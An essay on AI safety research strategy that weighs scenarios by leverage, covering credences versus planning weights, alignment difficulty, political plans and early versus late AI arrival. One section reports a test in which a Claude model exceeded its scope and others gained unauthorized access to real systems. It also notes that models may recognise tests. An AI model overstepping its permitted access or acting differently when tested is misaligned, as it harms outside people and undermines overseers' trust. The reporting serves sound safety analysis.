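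Until someone does this, the evidence gives a moderately strong reason to expect some distortion, which seems more likely to come from repeatedly going over a scenario than from wishing for it. If so, people who choose uncomfortable assumptions are also at risk, and a person can reduce the risk without giving up the method.

### Bets, savings and advice to others

A researcher who weights scenarios by impact when planning her work still needs her unweighted credences for other decisions. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will transform the economy within five years, and that her research would do nine times as much good if it does. Her planning weight for that scenario is then 75%, and she might reasonably spend most of her working time on it.

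She also has to decide whether to save for retirement. She estimates that a dollar she saves will be worth 1.5 times as much to her as a dollar she spends now if AI arrives late, and nothing if it arrives early. Under her credences, a saved dollar is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so she should save. Under her research weights, it would be worth only 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, and she would mistakenly spend everything, leaving herself without savings in the future she considers three times as likely. Ladish avoided this mistake by using his ordinary median for personal plans.

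Forecasts for other people should contain plain credences for a similar reason. A government official who asks when AI will arrive has her own leverage to consider, not the researcher's. If the researcher gives her a reweighted 75% instead of a plain credence of 25%, she may spend money on emergency measures that are wasteful at 25%, or neglect slower reforms that would help if AI arrived late.

Planning weights can also mislead a whole research community. Suppose ten colleagues each give a scenario a 20% chance, but all plan for it because their shared skills give them leverage there. A newcomer who hears them discuss little else in meetings may take this as strong evidence that the scenario is likely, although all ten think it probably won't happen. If she then tells them she has become more confident in it, they may count her opinion as further evidence. They could prevent this by stating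 their credences at the start of a planning document and noting that they chose the scenario for its leverage.

### How readers took "AI 2027"

Readers can mistake a scenario for a forecast even when its writers didn't choose it for its leverage. In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. Many readers took the date as a prediction, and some were puzzled to learn that the group expected these events to take longer.

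Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the group began writing. It had moved to 2028 by the time the story was nearly finished, but changing all the dates would have taken a lot of work. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was 2031. The other authors were happy to keep 2027 because they thought it was plausible enough and close enough to the most likely course of events.

The most likely year can come before the median and still be unlikely. For example, someone might put 10% on AI reaching a given level before 2027, 25% on 2027, 20% on 2028, and 45% on later years, with less than 20% on any one of them. Her most likely year is 2027 and her median is 2028, but she thinks there is a 75% chance that it won't happen in 2027. A step-by-step story also tends to put events too early. Someone who adds up every stage of a project might get four months but still expect it to take six, because something she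 can't name in advance will probably go wrong.

Readers disagreed about whether the authors should have chosen a later date. Some worried that if 2027 passed without anything dramatic, the public would dismiss the authors and miss their main point. Others thought it was right to warn people about a danger that might come much sooner than they expected, even if the chance was below 50%. Both arguments are about how a date would affect the audience, not how likely that date is.

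Writers of such stories can separately state the years by which they think the events are 25%, 50% and 75% likely to have happened. If the first page lists 2027, 2030 and 2038, readers will know that the writers thought 2027 would probably pass without the events happening.

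## Which levels of alignment difficulty repay research

A researcher with honest credences about how hard alignment is must also estimate how much her work would achieve at each level of difficulty. Many people in the field use the rule of thumb that effort does the most good where success and failure are about equally likely. This rule depends on an assumption about how effort changes the odds, and it can mislead someone who misinterprets her own 50% estimate.

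### Why even odds look best

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 15% chance means odds of 15 to 85. The rule assumes that a given effort multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start, which is the same as adding a fixed amount to their logarithm, the log odds.

If p is the chance of success and L is its log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), then p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), which is the logistic success curve. The slope of this curve is p(1 − p), the factor in the LessWrong commenter's rule for weighting arrival years. An effort that raises L by a small amount therefore raises p by about that amount times p(1 − p). This gain is largest when the chance of success is 50% and about 250 times smaller when it is 0.1%.

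In MIRI's 2017 dialogue, Amber pleads that raising the drone project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would do a lot of good. Coral replies that hard work doesn't add percentage points like that. She says that with enough tact, they might make Mr. Topaz five times as likely to succeed, improving his odds from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against, which adds about 4 in a million to his chance. If the project had started with a 15% chance, she says, it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise 15% to about 47%, a gain about 80,000 times as large.

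An improvement that multiplies the odds by k raises the probability from p to kp/(1 + (k − 1)p). The table gives the gain for a doubling of the odds and for Coral's factor of five.

| Chance of success before | Points gained if the odds double | Points gained if the odds rise fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 11.1 | 31.9 |
| 31% | 16.3 | 38.2 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 33.3 |
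| 85% | 6.9 | 11.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.08 |

A fivefold improvement in the odds of success does the most good when the starting chance is 31%, not 50%, because it then covers the steep part of the curve, from 31% to 69%. For an improvement by a factor of k, the best starting chance is 1/(1 + √k). One person's contribution is usually small enough that this is almost exactly 50%, but a funder deciding where to build up a whole field should prefer somewhat worse odds.

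Coral says only that success *often* follows such a curve. A team with a new approach, unrelated to anyone else's, might have a 2% chance of solving the problem alone. It would then remove 2% of the remaining chance of failure, which adds 1 percentage point to the overall chance of success if everyone else has a 50% chance of succeeding, and almost 2 points if they have a 1% chance. On this assumption, research helps most in the world where everyone else is least likely to succeed. The commenter who suggested that each doubling of the field cuts the remaining risk by 5% to 10% was assuming something similar.

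But the 2% has to hold in the grim world itself. A world is usually grim because new approaches fail there for the same reasons as the old ones, and in that case 2% is far too high. The grim world is the best one to work on only if a researcher has a reason to think that her approach avoids whatever defeats the others.

### Two meanings of 50%

Someone who says that humanity has a 50% chance may mean that the outcome is finely balanced, or that alignment is either easy or hopeless and she has no idea which. The rule gives the same leverage in both cases, but greatly overstates it in the second.

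Suppose a researcher is certain that the chance of success is 50%, and her project would double the odds. That would raise the chance by 16.7 percentage points. Now suppose she instead gives equal credence to a safe world, where the odds are 1,000:1 in favor, and a doomed one, where they are 1,000:1 against. Her overall chance is still 50%, but doubling the odds adds only 0.05 points in the safe world and 0.1 in the doomed one. The average gain is 0.075 points, less than a two-hundredth of the gain in the first case. If success were certain in one world and impossible in the other, her project would add nothing.

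For small improvements, the rule has an exact correction. If P is her overall chance of success, her average leverage is proportional to P(1 − P) minus the variance in the chance of success across worlds. When all worlds have the same chance, the variance is zero and the rule holds. When every world is either certain to go well or certain to go badly, the variance equals P(1 − P), so her average leverage is zero.

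The researcher with the one-year grant is much closer to the second case. Her estimates of humanity's chance in the three worlds (100%, 50% and 0%) give an overall chance of 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5, or 57.5%. If she applied the rule to that figure, a project that doubled the odds would seem to add 15.5 points. It would actually add 0.15 × 16.7, or 2.5 points.

So a P(doom) near one half is weak evidence that a person has much leverage. Two colleagues who both say 50% may disagree completely about whether research is worth doing, and they won't find this out until they compare their estimates for each possible world.

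### If the outcome is already fixed

A 2024 discussion on LessWrong raised a more philosophical worry about the doomed and safe worlds. Nate Soares of MIRI guessed that if humanity is heading for catastrophe, it is far from avoiding it. He thought that more than 75 chance quantum events would probably have to turn out differently to save humanity now. If each event is like a coin toss, the chance of that is below 1 in 2⁷⁵, or about 1 in 38 billion trillion. He said he hadn't worked out the estimate in detail.

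David Matolcsi asked why, in that case, Soares worked on AI safety at all, when he could pay for bed nets and reliably save people from malaria. Matolcsi pointed out that chance events decide which children are conceived, so they could have prevented Soares from existing. If all the chance events of the past 50 years could hardly affect the outcome, neither could Soares's career. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned, made a similar argument with numbers. If Soares's life's work lowers the risk of an AI takeover by 1 in 10 billion, then a chance illness that lasts a week changes the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion, which is billions of times more than 1 in 2⁷⁵.

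Soares agreed that chance matters far more over decades than over years, since different people would be born. But he thought Matolcsi was conflating how firmly physics fixes the outcome with how sure anyone is of what it will be. Soares didn't know how open the public would be to argument, or how sensibly governments would respond if opinion shifted. He asked whether a person in a fully deterministic universe, not knowing if the world would survive, would give up merely because the answer already existed. He also said his choices matter in the worlds where survival depends on them, however deterministic those worlds are.

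A small example supports Soares on determinism. Suppose solving alignment takes a fixed but unknown number of researcher-years, and the field will complete 1,000 before a solution is needed. Someone thinks there is a 3% chance that the number lies between 1,000 and 1,100, with every figure in that range equally likely. If she adds one researcher-year, she has a 3-in-10,000 chance of making the difference. Nothing in the example is random. Her extra year determines whether alignment is solved in time in only a few possible worlds, and she doesn't know whether she is in one of them.

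Matolcsi's argument still works as a test of consistency. A person who thinks a world is doomed by an enormous margin can't also think that a year of her work would help there. If she thinks nearly all the worlds she considers possible are doomed by that much, she should expect her work to achieve very little. Soares could answer that in some of the worlds he considers possible, the Earth only looks beyond saving.

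As the example shows, the rule fails because the slope of the success curve is the amount of credence near the level of effort the field will reach. Someone torn between "easy" and "hopeless" places most of her credence far from that level, on either side, so one more researcher is unlikely to change the outcome.

### Counting in bits of dignity

In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival and made raising them the goal. Doubling the odds always adds one bit, which raises a 50% chance of survival by 16.7 percentage points and a 0.1% chance by 0.1. He offered the measure mainly as an emotional aid for people who feel that their work doesn't change the chance of survival at all.

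If each option leads to a known chance of survival, maximizing log odds favors the same option as maximizing probability, because log odds rise whenever probability rises. The two goals can favor different options when a person averages over several worlds, or over several ways a project might turn out.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is balanced, with a 50% chance of survival, and an 80% chance that it is grim, with a 0.1% chance of survival. One project would double the odds of survival in the balanced world, a gain of one bit. Another would quadruple them in the grim world, a gain of two bits. On average, the first project gains 0.2 bits and the second 1.6, so someone maximizing expected log odds should choose the second. But the first adds 3.3 percentage points to the overall chance of survival and the second adds 0.24, so choosing the second gives up more than nine tenths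 of the available benefit.

Counting in bits also distorts attitudes to risk. A gamble with equal odds of leading to a 3% or a 0.01% chance of survival gives humanity about a 1.5% chance overall. Yet its average log odds are worse than those of a sure 1% chance, because falling to 0.01% loses so many bits. Close to certainty, counting in bits favors the gamble instead. An even gamble between 97% and 99.99% has better average log odds than a sure 99%, although it lowers the overall chance to 98.5%. And if any world has a survival chance of exactly zero, the average is minus infinity whatever anyone does there.

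Yudkowsky's measure does capture the value of early improvements, which percentage points hide. Starting from Coral's odds of 1,000,000:1 against, seven fivefold improvements bring the chance of success to only 7%. The eighth raises it to 28%, the ninth to 66%, and the tenth to 91%. Measured in percentage points, almost all the gain comes from the last three improvements, but those three would have achieved almost nothing without the first seven.

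This can make research in a grim world much more valuable than Coral's example suggests. On its own, the first fivefold improvement raises the chance of success by 4 in a million. But suppose there is a 10% chance that nine similar improvements will also arrive. If they do, this one raises the chance of success from 66% to 91%, so its average gain is about 2.5 percentage points. An ordinary expected value calculation captures this without using bits, provided the researcher considers what other people are likely to contribute. She also has to assume that improvements keep multiplying the odds as success becomes more likely, which nobody has tested for alignment.

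### Five levels and the "affectable" one

The essay on alignment by default that uses the phrase "affectable worlds" has a scale of five positions on how hard alignment is. Its author says how plausible each one is:

| Position | What would keep AI aligned | The author's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong alignment by default | Intelligence itself, which brings good goals with it | Lacks strong evidence |
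| Semi-weak alignment by default | Companies' interest in selling safe and useful products | Low credence, but not negligible |
| Weak alignment by default | Market pressure together with ordinary concern among staff, social norms and the usual policy responses | Substantial credence |
| Tractable alignment | Special but feasible efforts in research and policy | Slightly below 50% |
| Intractable alignment | Only radical limits on AI development | About the same as semi-weak |

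The author concludes that people should concentrate on the tractable world. Extra effort achieves little or nothing in the first three worlds, and in the last one it has to overcome immense international coordination problems. Preparing for the last world may even do harm, because policies designed for it could backfire if alignment is tractable.

This conclusion follows partly from the author's definition of the tractable world as one where special effort is both necessary and sufficient. That makes the effort as a whole extremely valuable there, but a person choosing a career controls only a small part of it. If thousands of others will already supply enough effort, the chance of success might be 95%, and doubling the odds would add only 2.4 percentage points. In a harder world with a 30% chance, doubling the odds would add 16.2 points. One more researcher may therefore be most useful near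 the border with intractable alignment, where the planned effort may not be enough.

The scale also ranks worlds by how useful work on misalignment is in general, although the impact depends on the kind of work. In a world where alignment is intractable, a treaty expert's impact depends on the odds of getting an agreement, which may be well above zero.

### Staying with the hard problem

Some people go further and assume that alignment is easy, on the grounds that everyone is doomed otherwise. A LessWrong post opposing this urges researchers to keep working on hard alignment and not to abandon true assumptions. If alignment is hard, even a small contribution to the real problem is worth more than solving an easier one.

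Several people who replied said they weren't playing to an out, because they had come to believe that the hard problem rested on a mistaken picture of AI. They argued that language models seem to learn a lot about human values just from predicting text, so training might only have to connect that knowledge to what the models do. Others answered that understanding what people want is different from wanting it, and that a dangerous superintelligence would understand people perfectly well. Both sides were planning for the world they expected, so calculating leverage couldn't settle their disagreement.

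A researcher who is unsure who is right has another reason to consider the harder problem. Methods that hold up against a system trying to defeat them will often work on a more cooperative one, but methods designed for cooperative systems may be useless against an adversarial one. Work on the hard case can therefore have an impact in several worlds, as project H did. However, it is slower and more likely to fail, and it may be unnecessary in an easy world.

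MIRI responds to extreme difficulty by working on policy instead of technical research. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, but they argue that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could still avert it. In terms of the success curve, they think technical research is on the flat part at the bottom, while politics may not be. Someone who thinks the political odds are just as bad could accept their estimate of the technical difficulty and still reject their plan.

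Researchers at Anthropic have mostly bet that alignment is of intermediate difficulty. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) judged most current models to be pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the company looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its approaches, while things look grim for everyone to people who think the problems go well beyond that.

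A 2025 Anthropic agenda includes a way to find out whether the bet is failing. Researchers would audit a model several times during training, using many methods in parallel. If they saw signs of misalignment, they would look for the cause, rewind the training and try again. They would repeat this until a model seemed well aligned or they kept failing in consistent ways, in which case they would change plans and explain as best they could why alignment didn't seem tractable.

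The number of attempts it takes to pass the audits is important evidence about whether the world is hard. Suppose that in a hard world every attempt produces a misaligned model, and the audits catch 80% of them. After ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one misaligned model has passed. A pass within ten attempts would be weak evidence, since it would be almost as likely in a hard world as in an easy one. A pass on the first attempt would be much stronger evidence, because it would have only a 20% chance of happening in the hard world.

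### Agendas that depend on political will

How hard alignment is depends partly on how hard people try. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, used to think that preventing misalignment would take a fundamental insight. He now thinks that about 40 measures, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the problem. But he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or willingness to adopt. If he is right, someone who can get companies to adopt these measures would have more impact than a researcher who devises another one.

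Greenblatt sorts the possibilities into plans by level of political will. Plan D is roughly the present situation, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to implement safety measures. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, though he now expects a smaller difference.

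With Greenblatt's original figures, a campaign that makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely lowers the risk by 0.38 points. Suppose a technical project would lower the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44% and do nothing under Plan A. Someone who thinks Plan D is 80% likely would expect the project to lower the overall risk by 0.8 points. To match that, the campaign would have to make Plan A about 2 points more likely, or about 4 points if the gap in risk between the plans is half as large as Greenblatt first thought. Neither effect is realistic for one person, but she needs to estimate the ratio between them.

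The blogger Scott Alexander uses a simpler division in *Against SURA* (2026). Plan A is a global pause that lasts for decades if possible. If nobody manages to stop the race, Plan C is for the leading companies that take alignment seriously to pause together for as long as their lead over the others allows, and to spend that time on alignment research with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Alexander favors working as hard as possible for Plan A, where he thinks the chances of survival are highest, while staying ready to carry out Plan C well. He argues against the idea that companies and employees should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, with no plan for what happens if the race continues.

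Public awareness and technology for verifying a treaty help with Plan A, while strong alignment teams at the leading companies and a long lead for those companies help with Plan C. So a person who joins one of those teams is giving a lot of weight in their planning to worlds where political efforts fail.

Plan C's usefulness also depends on how hard alignment is technically. A commenter in another forum discussion suggested that the disagreement is about how the chance of solving alignment changes with the amount of lead time spent on it. If six months would raise the chance from 20% to 40%, preparing to use those months well is among the best things anyone could do. If alignment needs 20 years of research, six months will hardly matter, and only a long pause would help.

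*Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), published on the website of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, objects that Plan C amounts to one group declaring itself the good guys and accelerating. This objection affects the impact calculation as well as the ethics. One employee can reasonably treat political will as given, but if the leading companies all treat a pause as unlikely and race to build up a lead, they make a pause less likely. When they weight the world where politics fails, they therefore can't treat its probability as independent of their choice.

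### What recent tests reveal about difficulty

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported a worrying result from a test of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The testers had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. They had deliberately left it with internet access, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

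Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident, and three others in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in earlier documents about its models but had not managed to remove them, which is some evidence against the most optimistic positions on the five-step scale. It is less clear whether the incidents point to a tractable world or a hopeless one, because people noticed these failures and may be able to train them away.

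The researcher with the one-year grant might guess that such incidents had a 20% chance of happening in the easy world, 50% in the in-between case, and 60% in the hopeless world. By Bayes' rule, her credences would then move from 50%, 15% and 35% to about 26%, 19% and 55%. The case for her technical project improves only slightly. Most of the credence lost by the easy world goes to the hopeless one, so the news strengthens the case for a campaign to slow AI down more than the case for her project.

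Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's current models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all of their behavior without the company knowing. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report's argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its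 methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

For someone choosing a research agenda, METR's reason for finding the risk low matters more than the finding itself. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is low-risk whether alignment is easy, tractable or hopeless, so the finding should hardly change anyone's credences about difficulty. It would have been much more informative if METR had found the risk low because the alignment training demonstrably worked, or had found that the training failed however often Anthropic repeated it.

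Better evidence about the difficulty of alignment is currently hard to get. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or only taught them to do well on those benchmarks. To learn how difficult alignment is, researchers would need to know how many attempts each fix took, whether it still worked in situations nobody had trained for, and whether failures become harder to find as models improve. Companies could publish much of this, and a researcher who is unsure whether alignment is easy or hopeless might do more good by helping to collect it than by starting a project that is useful only if the difficulty is somewhere in between.

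## Whether early or late arrival of advanced AI offers more leverage

A project's impact depends on both when advanced AI arrives and how hard alignment is. A method that takes ten years to test is no use if AI companies automate their research in two, and a fix for today's models may be obsolete by 2045. Many people in the field think early arrival deserves more of their effort than its probability alone justifies. The argument for this view is strongest for people who can start useful work on preventing an AI takeover right away. It is weaker for funders and students, and it may fail altogether for people who want to improve a future in which humanity stays in control.

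### Why early arrival might deserve extra weight

In a comment on Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt argued that most people should focus on short timelines because their work has more leverage if advanced AI arrives early. He still seemed to accept Ord's view that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates.

Part of his reason is that few people work on the problem now. Suppose, for example, that the field has 1,000 researchers, has done 4,000 researcher-years of work, and grows by 20% a year. The total will be 5,000 researcher-years if AI arrives in one year and about 30,000 if it arrives in ten. Suppose also that each doubling of the total cuts the remaining risk by the same fraction, and that the remaining risk is equally large at both dates. One more researcher-year then lowers the risk six times as much if AI arrives early. The ratio would be smaller for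 someone who spent her year training others, because with late arrival her students would have time to train students of their own.

Greenblatt also thinks early scenarios are easier to plan for, because less will have changed. Someone preparing for 2027 can study the companies, models and officials that will probably be involved, but would have to guess at them for 2045. He adds that people think more concretely about things that feel close, which he expects to reduce bias. The experiments on explanation suggest that concreteness can also create bias, since going over a concrete scenario tends to make it seem more likely.

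His remaining argument about leverage is that early arrival is more dangerous and most kinds of work achieve more in riskier worlds. He notes that this depends on his estimate of the risk. On the logistic success curve, leverage rises with risk only until the chance of catastrophe reaches 50%. If that chance is 15% with late arrival and 45% with early arrival, the factor p(1 − p) rises from 0.13 to 0.25, so leverage nearly doubles. But if early arrival means a 95% chance of catastrophe, the factor is only 0.05, and late arrival offers more leverage.

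Leverage would matter little if early arrival were very unlikely. Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance of full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI came late, and thought the reverse was less true.

Greenblatt didn't expect work planned for short timelines to do much harm if advanced AI arrived late. One reader doubted this because Anthropic and other companies justify building frontier models by saying that AI may come soon and that careful people should be in the lead. Another reader replied that Greenblatt's advice wasn't meant for those companies' employees. The first reader's worry still applies to anyone whose plan speeds up AI development, since the arrival date then depends partly on their own choice.

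The objection Greenblatt took most seriously is that a large share of the work should go into improving the future beyond just preventing catastrophe, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He did not accept either claim, but he was very uncertain.

### Forethought's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

The note that Forethought published in January 2026, by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, had already argued that work on improving the future has more leverage if AI comes late. It compares three dates by which AI research and development might be fully automated:

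- End of 2027: One of today's leading American companies very probably gets there first. Better software drives rapid progress, most governments and industries have barely adopted AI, and there is no binding international agreement. People working on AI safety have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well.
- End of 2035: The United States probably still leads, but China may have overtaken it, and other companies may have replaced today's leaders. AI at least as good as today's has been spreading through the economy for a decade. Progress after automation is probably slower than in the 2027 scenario.
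- End of 2045: China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. The AI safety community has had 20 more years to understand the problem and build up resources, and it may be able to put many human-level AIs to work during the transition.

Taylor and MacAskill distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk times the value of a future without a takeover. The other is to make a future without a takeover better, which is worth the improvement times the chance of avoiding a takeover. Suppose the chance of avoiding a takeover is 70%, and a future without one is worth 0.2 on a scale where 1 is close to the best possible. Raising the 70% to 71% adds 0.002, while raising the 0.2 to 0.21 adds 0.007.

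The estimated value of a future without a takeover is the chance that things turn out close to the best possible, calculated by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that there is no takeover and that the earlier steps have gone well. The figures in each cell are for 2027, 2035 and 2045.

| Step | Taylor | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people gaining control of nearly everything does not happen | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
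| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values to start from | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| They think their values through well and bargain successfully with others | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.27, 0.14 | 0.044, 0.068, 0.043 |

Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. With 0.16, the future is about 75% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, rather than the 93% given in the note, but 2035 still ranks first.

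Preventing a takeover does more good if the future it protects is better. By Taylor's figures, removing one percentage point of takeover risk is worth 0.0027 in the 2035 scenario and 0.0021 in the 2027 scenario. Removing 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario would therefore do as much good as removing one point in the 2035 scenario. By MacAskill's figures, it would take 1.54 points.

These thresholds compare only leverage, so they are enough to choose between the two dates only if someone thinks both are equally likely. If she thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, she could remove between a quarter and a third less risk in the 2027 scenario and still do as much expected good.

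The thresholds depend mostly on the last two steps in the table. If these steps had the same probability at every date, the 2035 future would be only 4% better than the 2027 one by Taylor's figures and 6% better by MacAskill's. Taylor describes her numbers for both steps as "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is especially unsure of the final one. Anyone who distrusts those guesses has little reason to demand much more risk reduction from work aimed at 2027.

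The two authors have clearer reasons for the first step. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it, at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in the 2035 one and 50% in the 2045 one. She thinks such a lead would result in extreme concentration of power about half the time. If the United States dominates instead, she expects the risk of a coup to fall from 22% to 10% and then 7%, because slower progress gives institutions longer to prepare. The middle date looks best because the risk from China rises with later arrival while the risk of a coup falls.

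### Different advice for workers and funders

Whether someone can remove enough extra risk in the 2027 scenario depends on what she can contribute. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field well can do so. They could start immediately, and with so little time, skilled people would be scarcer than money.

Funders, by contrast, would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully by the end of 2027, because new organizations take time to hire and train people. If they have until 2035, their resources can also grow. Forethought's note estimates that the effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, which would multiply its resources by two to six over eight years. By then, funders might also be able to pay for human-level AI researchers, which would make large sums far easier to spend. However, governments and other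 donors will probably be spending more too, and there may be less risk left to reduce. The note still recommends that funders concentrate on arrival dates closer to 2035.

In the note, Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future, rather than prevent a takeover, focus on scenarios around 2045. This work matters only if there is no takeover, and they think humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI comes late, because the field will have grown and institutions will have had more warning. If the chance of avoiding a takeover were 60% with early arrival and 90% with late arrival, the same improvement would be worth 1.5 times as much with late arrival.

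That calculation assumes people could improve the future equally well at either date, which the note treats as uncertain. If advanced AI arrives later, researchers would better understand problems such as AI-enabled coups. But many people who care about safety now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them, so unusual concerns, such as whether AIs are conscious, may get attention that they wouldn't get in a government project or in China. Takeover might also be less likely with early arrival than the note assumes, since current models learn from human text and may be unusually easy to align.

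Taylor and MacAskill place little confidence in their numbers. They first expected the future to be most valuable if AI came late, and changed their minds partly because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely China would be to lead. They write that they could easily have ranked the early scenario first with a slightly different model, or on another day. Their more durable point is that someone choosing which AI arrival date to focus on should ask what kind of future she would be saving, as well as how much risk she could remove.

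### Whether to start a five-year book

All three of Forethought's dates are plausible under Ord's own forecast. In *Broad Timelines*, he gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks people in the field underrate projects that take five years or more to produce results.

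For example, Toby Ord used to think AI was too close for him to write another book after *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk. He estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and become influential. Since he puts only about a 20% chance on transformative AI arriving in that time, he concludes that the book keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

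That figure is correct for the book alone, but an author also has to compare the book with her alternatives. Suppose she could instead do a quick project that does one unit of good if AI arrives more than five years from now and three units if it arrives sooner, because early worlds have three times the leverage. The project is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units. Early arrival has a probability of only 20%, but it accounts for 0.6 of those units, which gives it 43% of the planning weight.

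To match the quick project, the book would have to do 1.75 units of good if AI came late, since 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4. If early worlds had no extra leverage, 1.25 units would be enough. A book that did two units of good would be worth 1.6, so it would still be the better choice. The table shows how the comparison changes as early arrival becomes more likely.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Share of its value the book keeps | Planning weight on early arrival | Good the book must do if AI comes late |
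|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 43% | 1.75 units |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 4 units |
| 80% | 20% | 92% | 13 units |

Much of the quick project's advantage comes from Greenblatt's point that such work stays useful if AI arrives later. If the project did no good after five years, the book would need to do only 0.75 units of good to match it at Ord's 20%. So an author deciding whether to start a book should ask how much of her alternative work would still be useful in 2040, as well as how soon she expects AI.

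Ord writes that direct work on AI safety and governance gets an extra multiplier now because these fields are more neglected than they will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be her best option about half the time once she takes AI timelines into account. That seems reasonable if she puts the chance of AI arriving early near 20% and her best option is several times better than the next, which he says is common. If she puts the chance at 80%, very few books would still be her best option.

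### Work that takes decades or grows over time

*Different strategies in AI safety pay off on different timescales*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents one argument for leaving slow work until later. If timelines are long, delaying work does little harm. A person could spend two years on urgent work, then turn to slower projects if advanced AI still hadn't arrived.

This is often true for a single project such as a book. Ord's figures imply that transformative AI has about a 4% chance of arriving in each year between 5 and 12 years from now. Waiting two years to start the book would lower its chance of being in time from 80% to about 71%.

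Delay does more harm if the work compounds. A movement that grows by 20% a year and starts two years late will be about 30% smaller at every later date, however long AI takes. Forethought's note argues more generally that people can't postpone all long-term work without losing something. Ord's best examples are of compounding work. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. AI governance was an unfamiliar idea to him when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, and the field now employs hundreds of people. But he chose these successes in hindsight, so they show how much such projects can achieve, not how often they work.

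Ord also warns that AI that arrives late will enter a very different world. By 2035, an investment bubble may have burst and wiped out today's leading AI companies, and American export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. People who warned of AI risk may have lost credibility because nothing dramatic had happened. He recommends being less willing to compromise one's values to please whoever holds power now, and spending less time on daily AI news. These possible changes support Greenblatt's claim that late scenarios are harder to aim at, but they also suggest choosing slow projects that don't depend on particular companies or politicians.

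The reprogenetics FAQ of August 2026 defends genetic engineering, a much slower project that would do almost no good if AGI arrived within 15 years. Its calculation uses a constant yearly chance of AGI. Under that assumption, if the median is four years away, there is only a 1.3% chance that AGI takes more than 25 years. But Daniel Kokotajlo, whose median was also about four years away in the forecast Ord discusses, gave that a 10% chance. So two people with the same median can disagree by a factor of nearly eight about the chance that a 25-year project will finish before AGI arrives.

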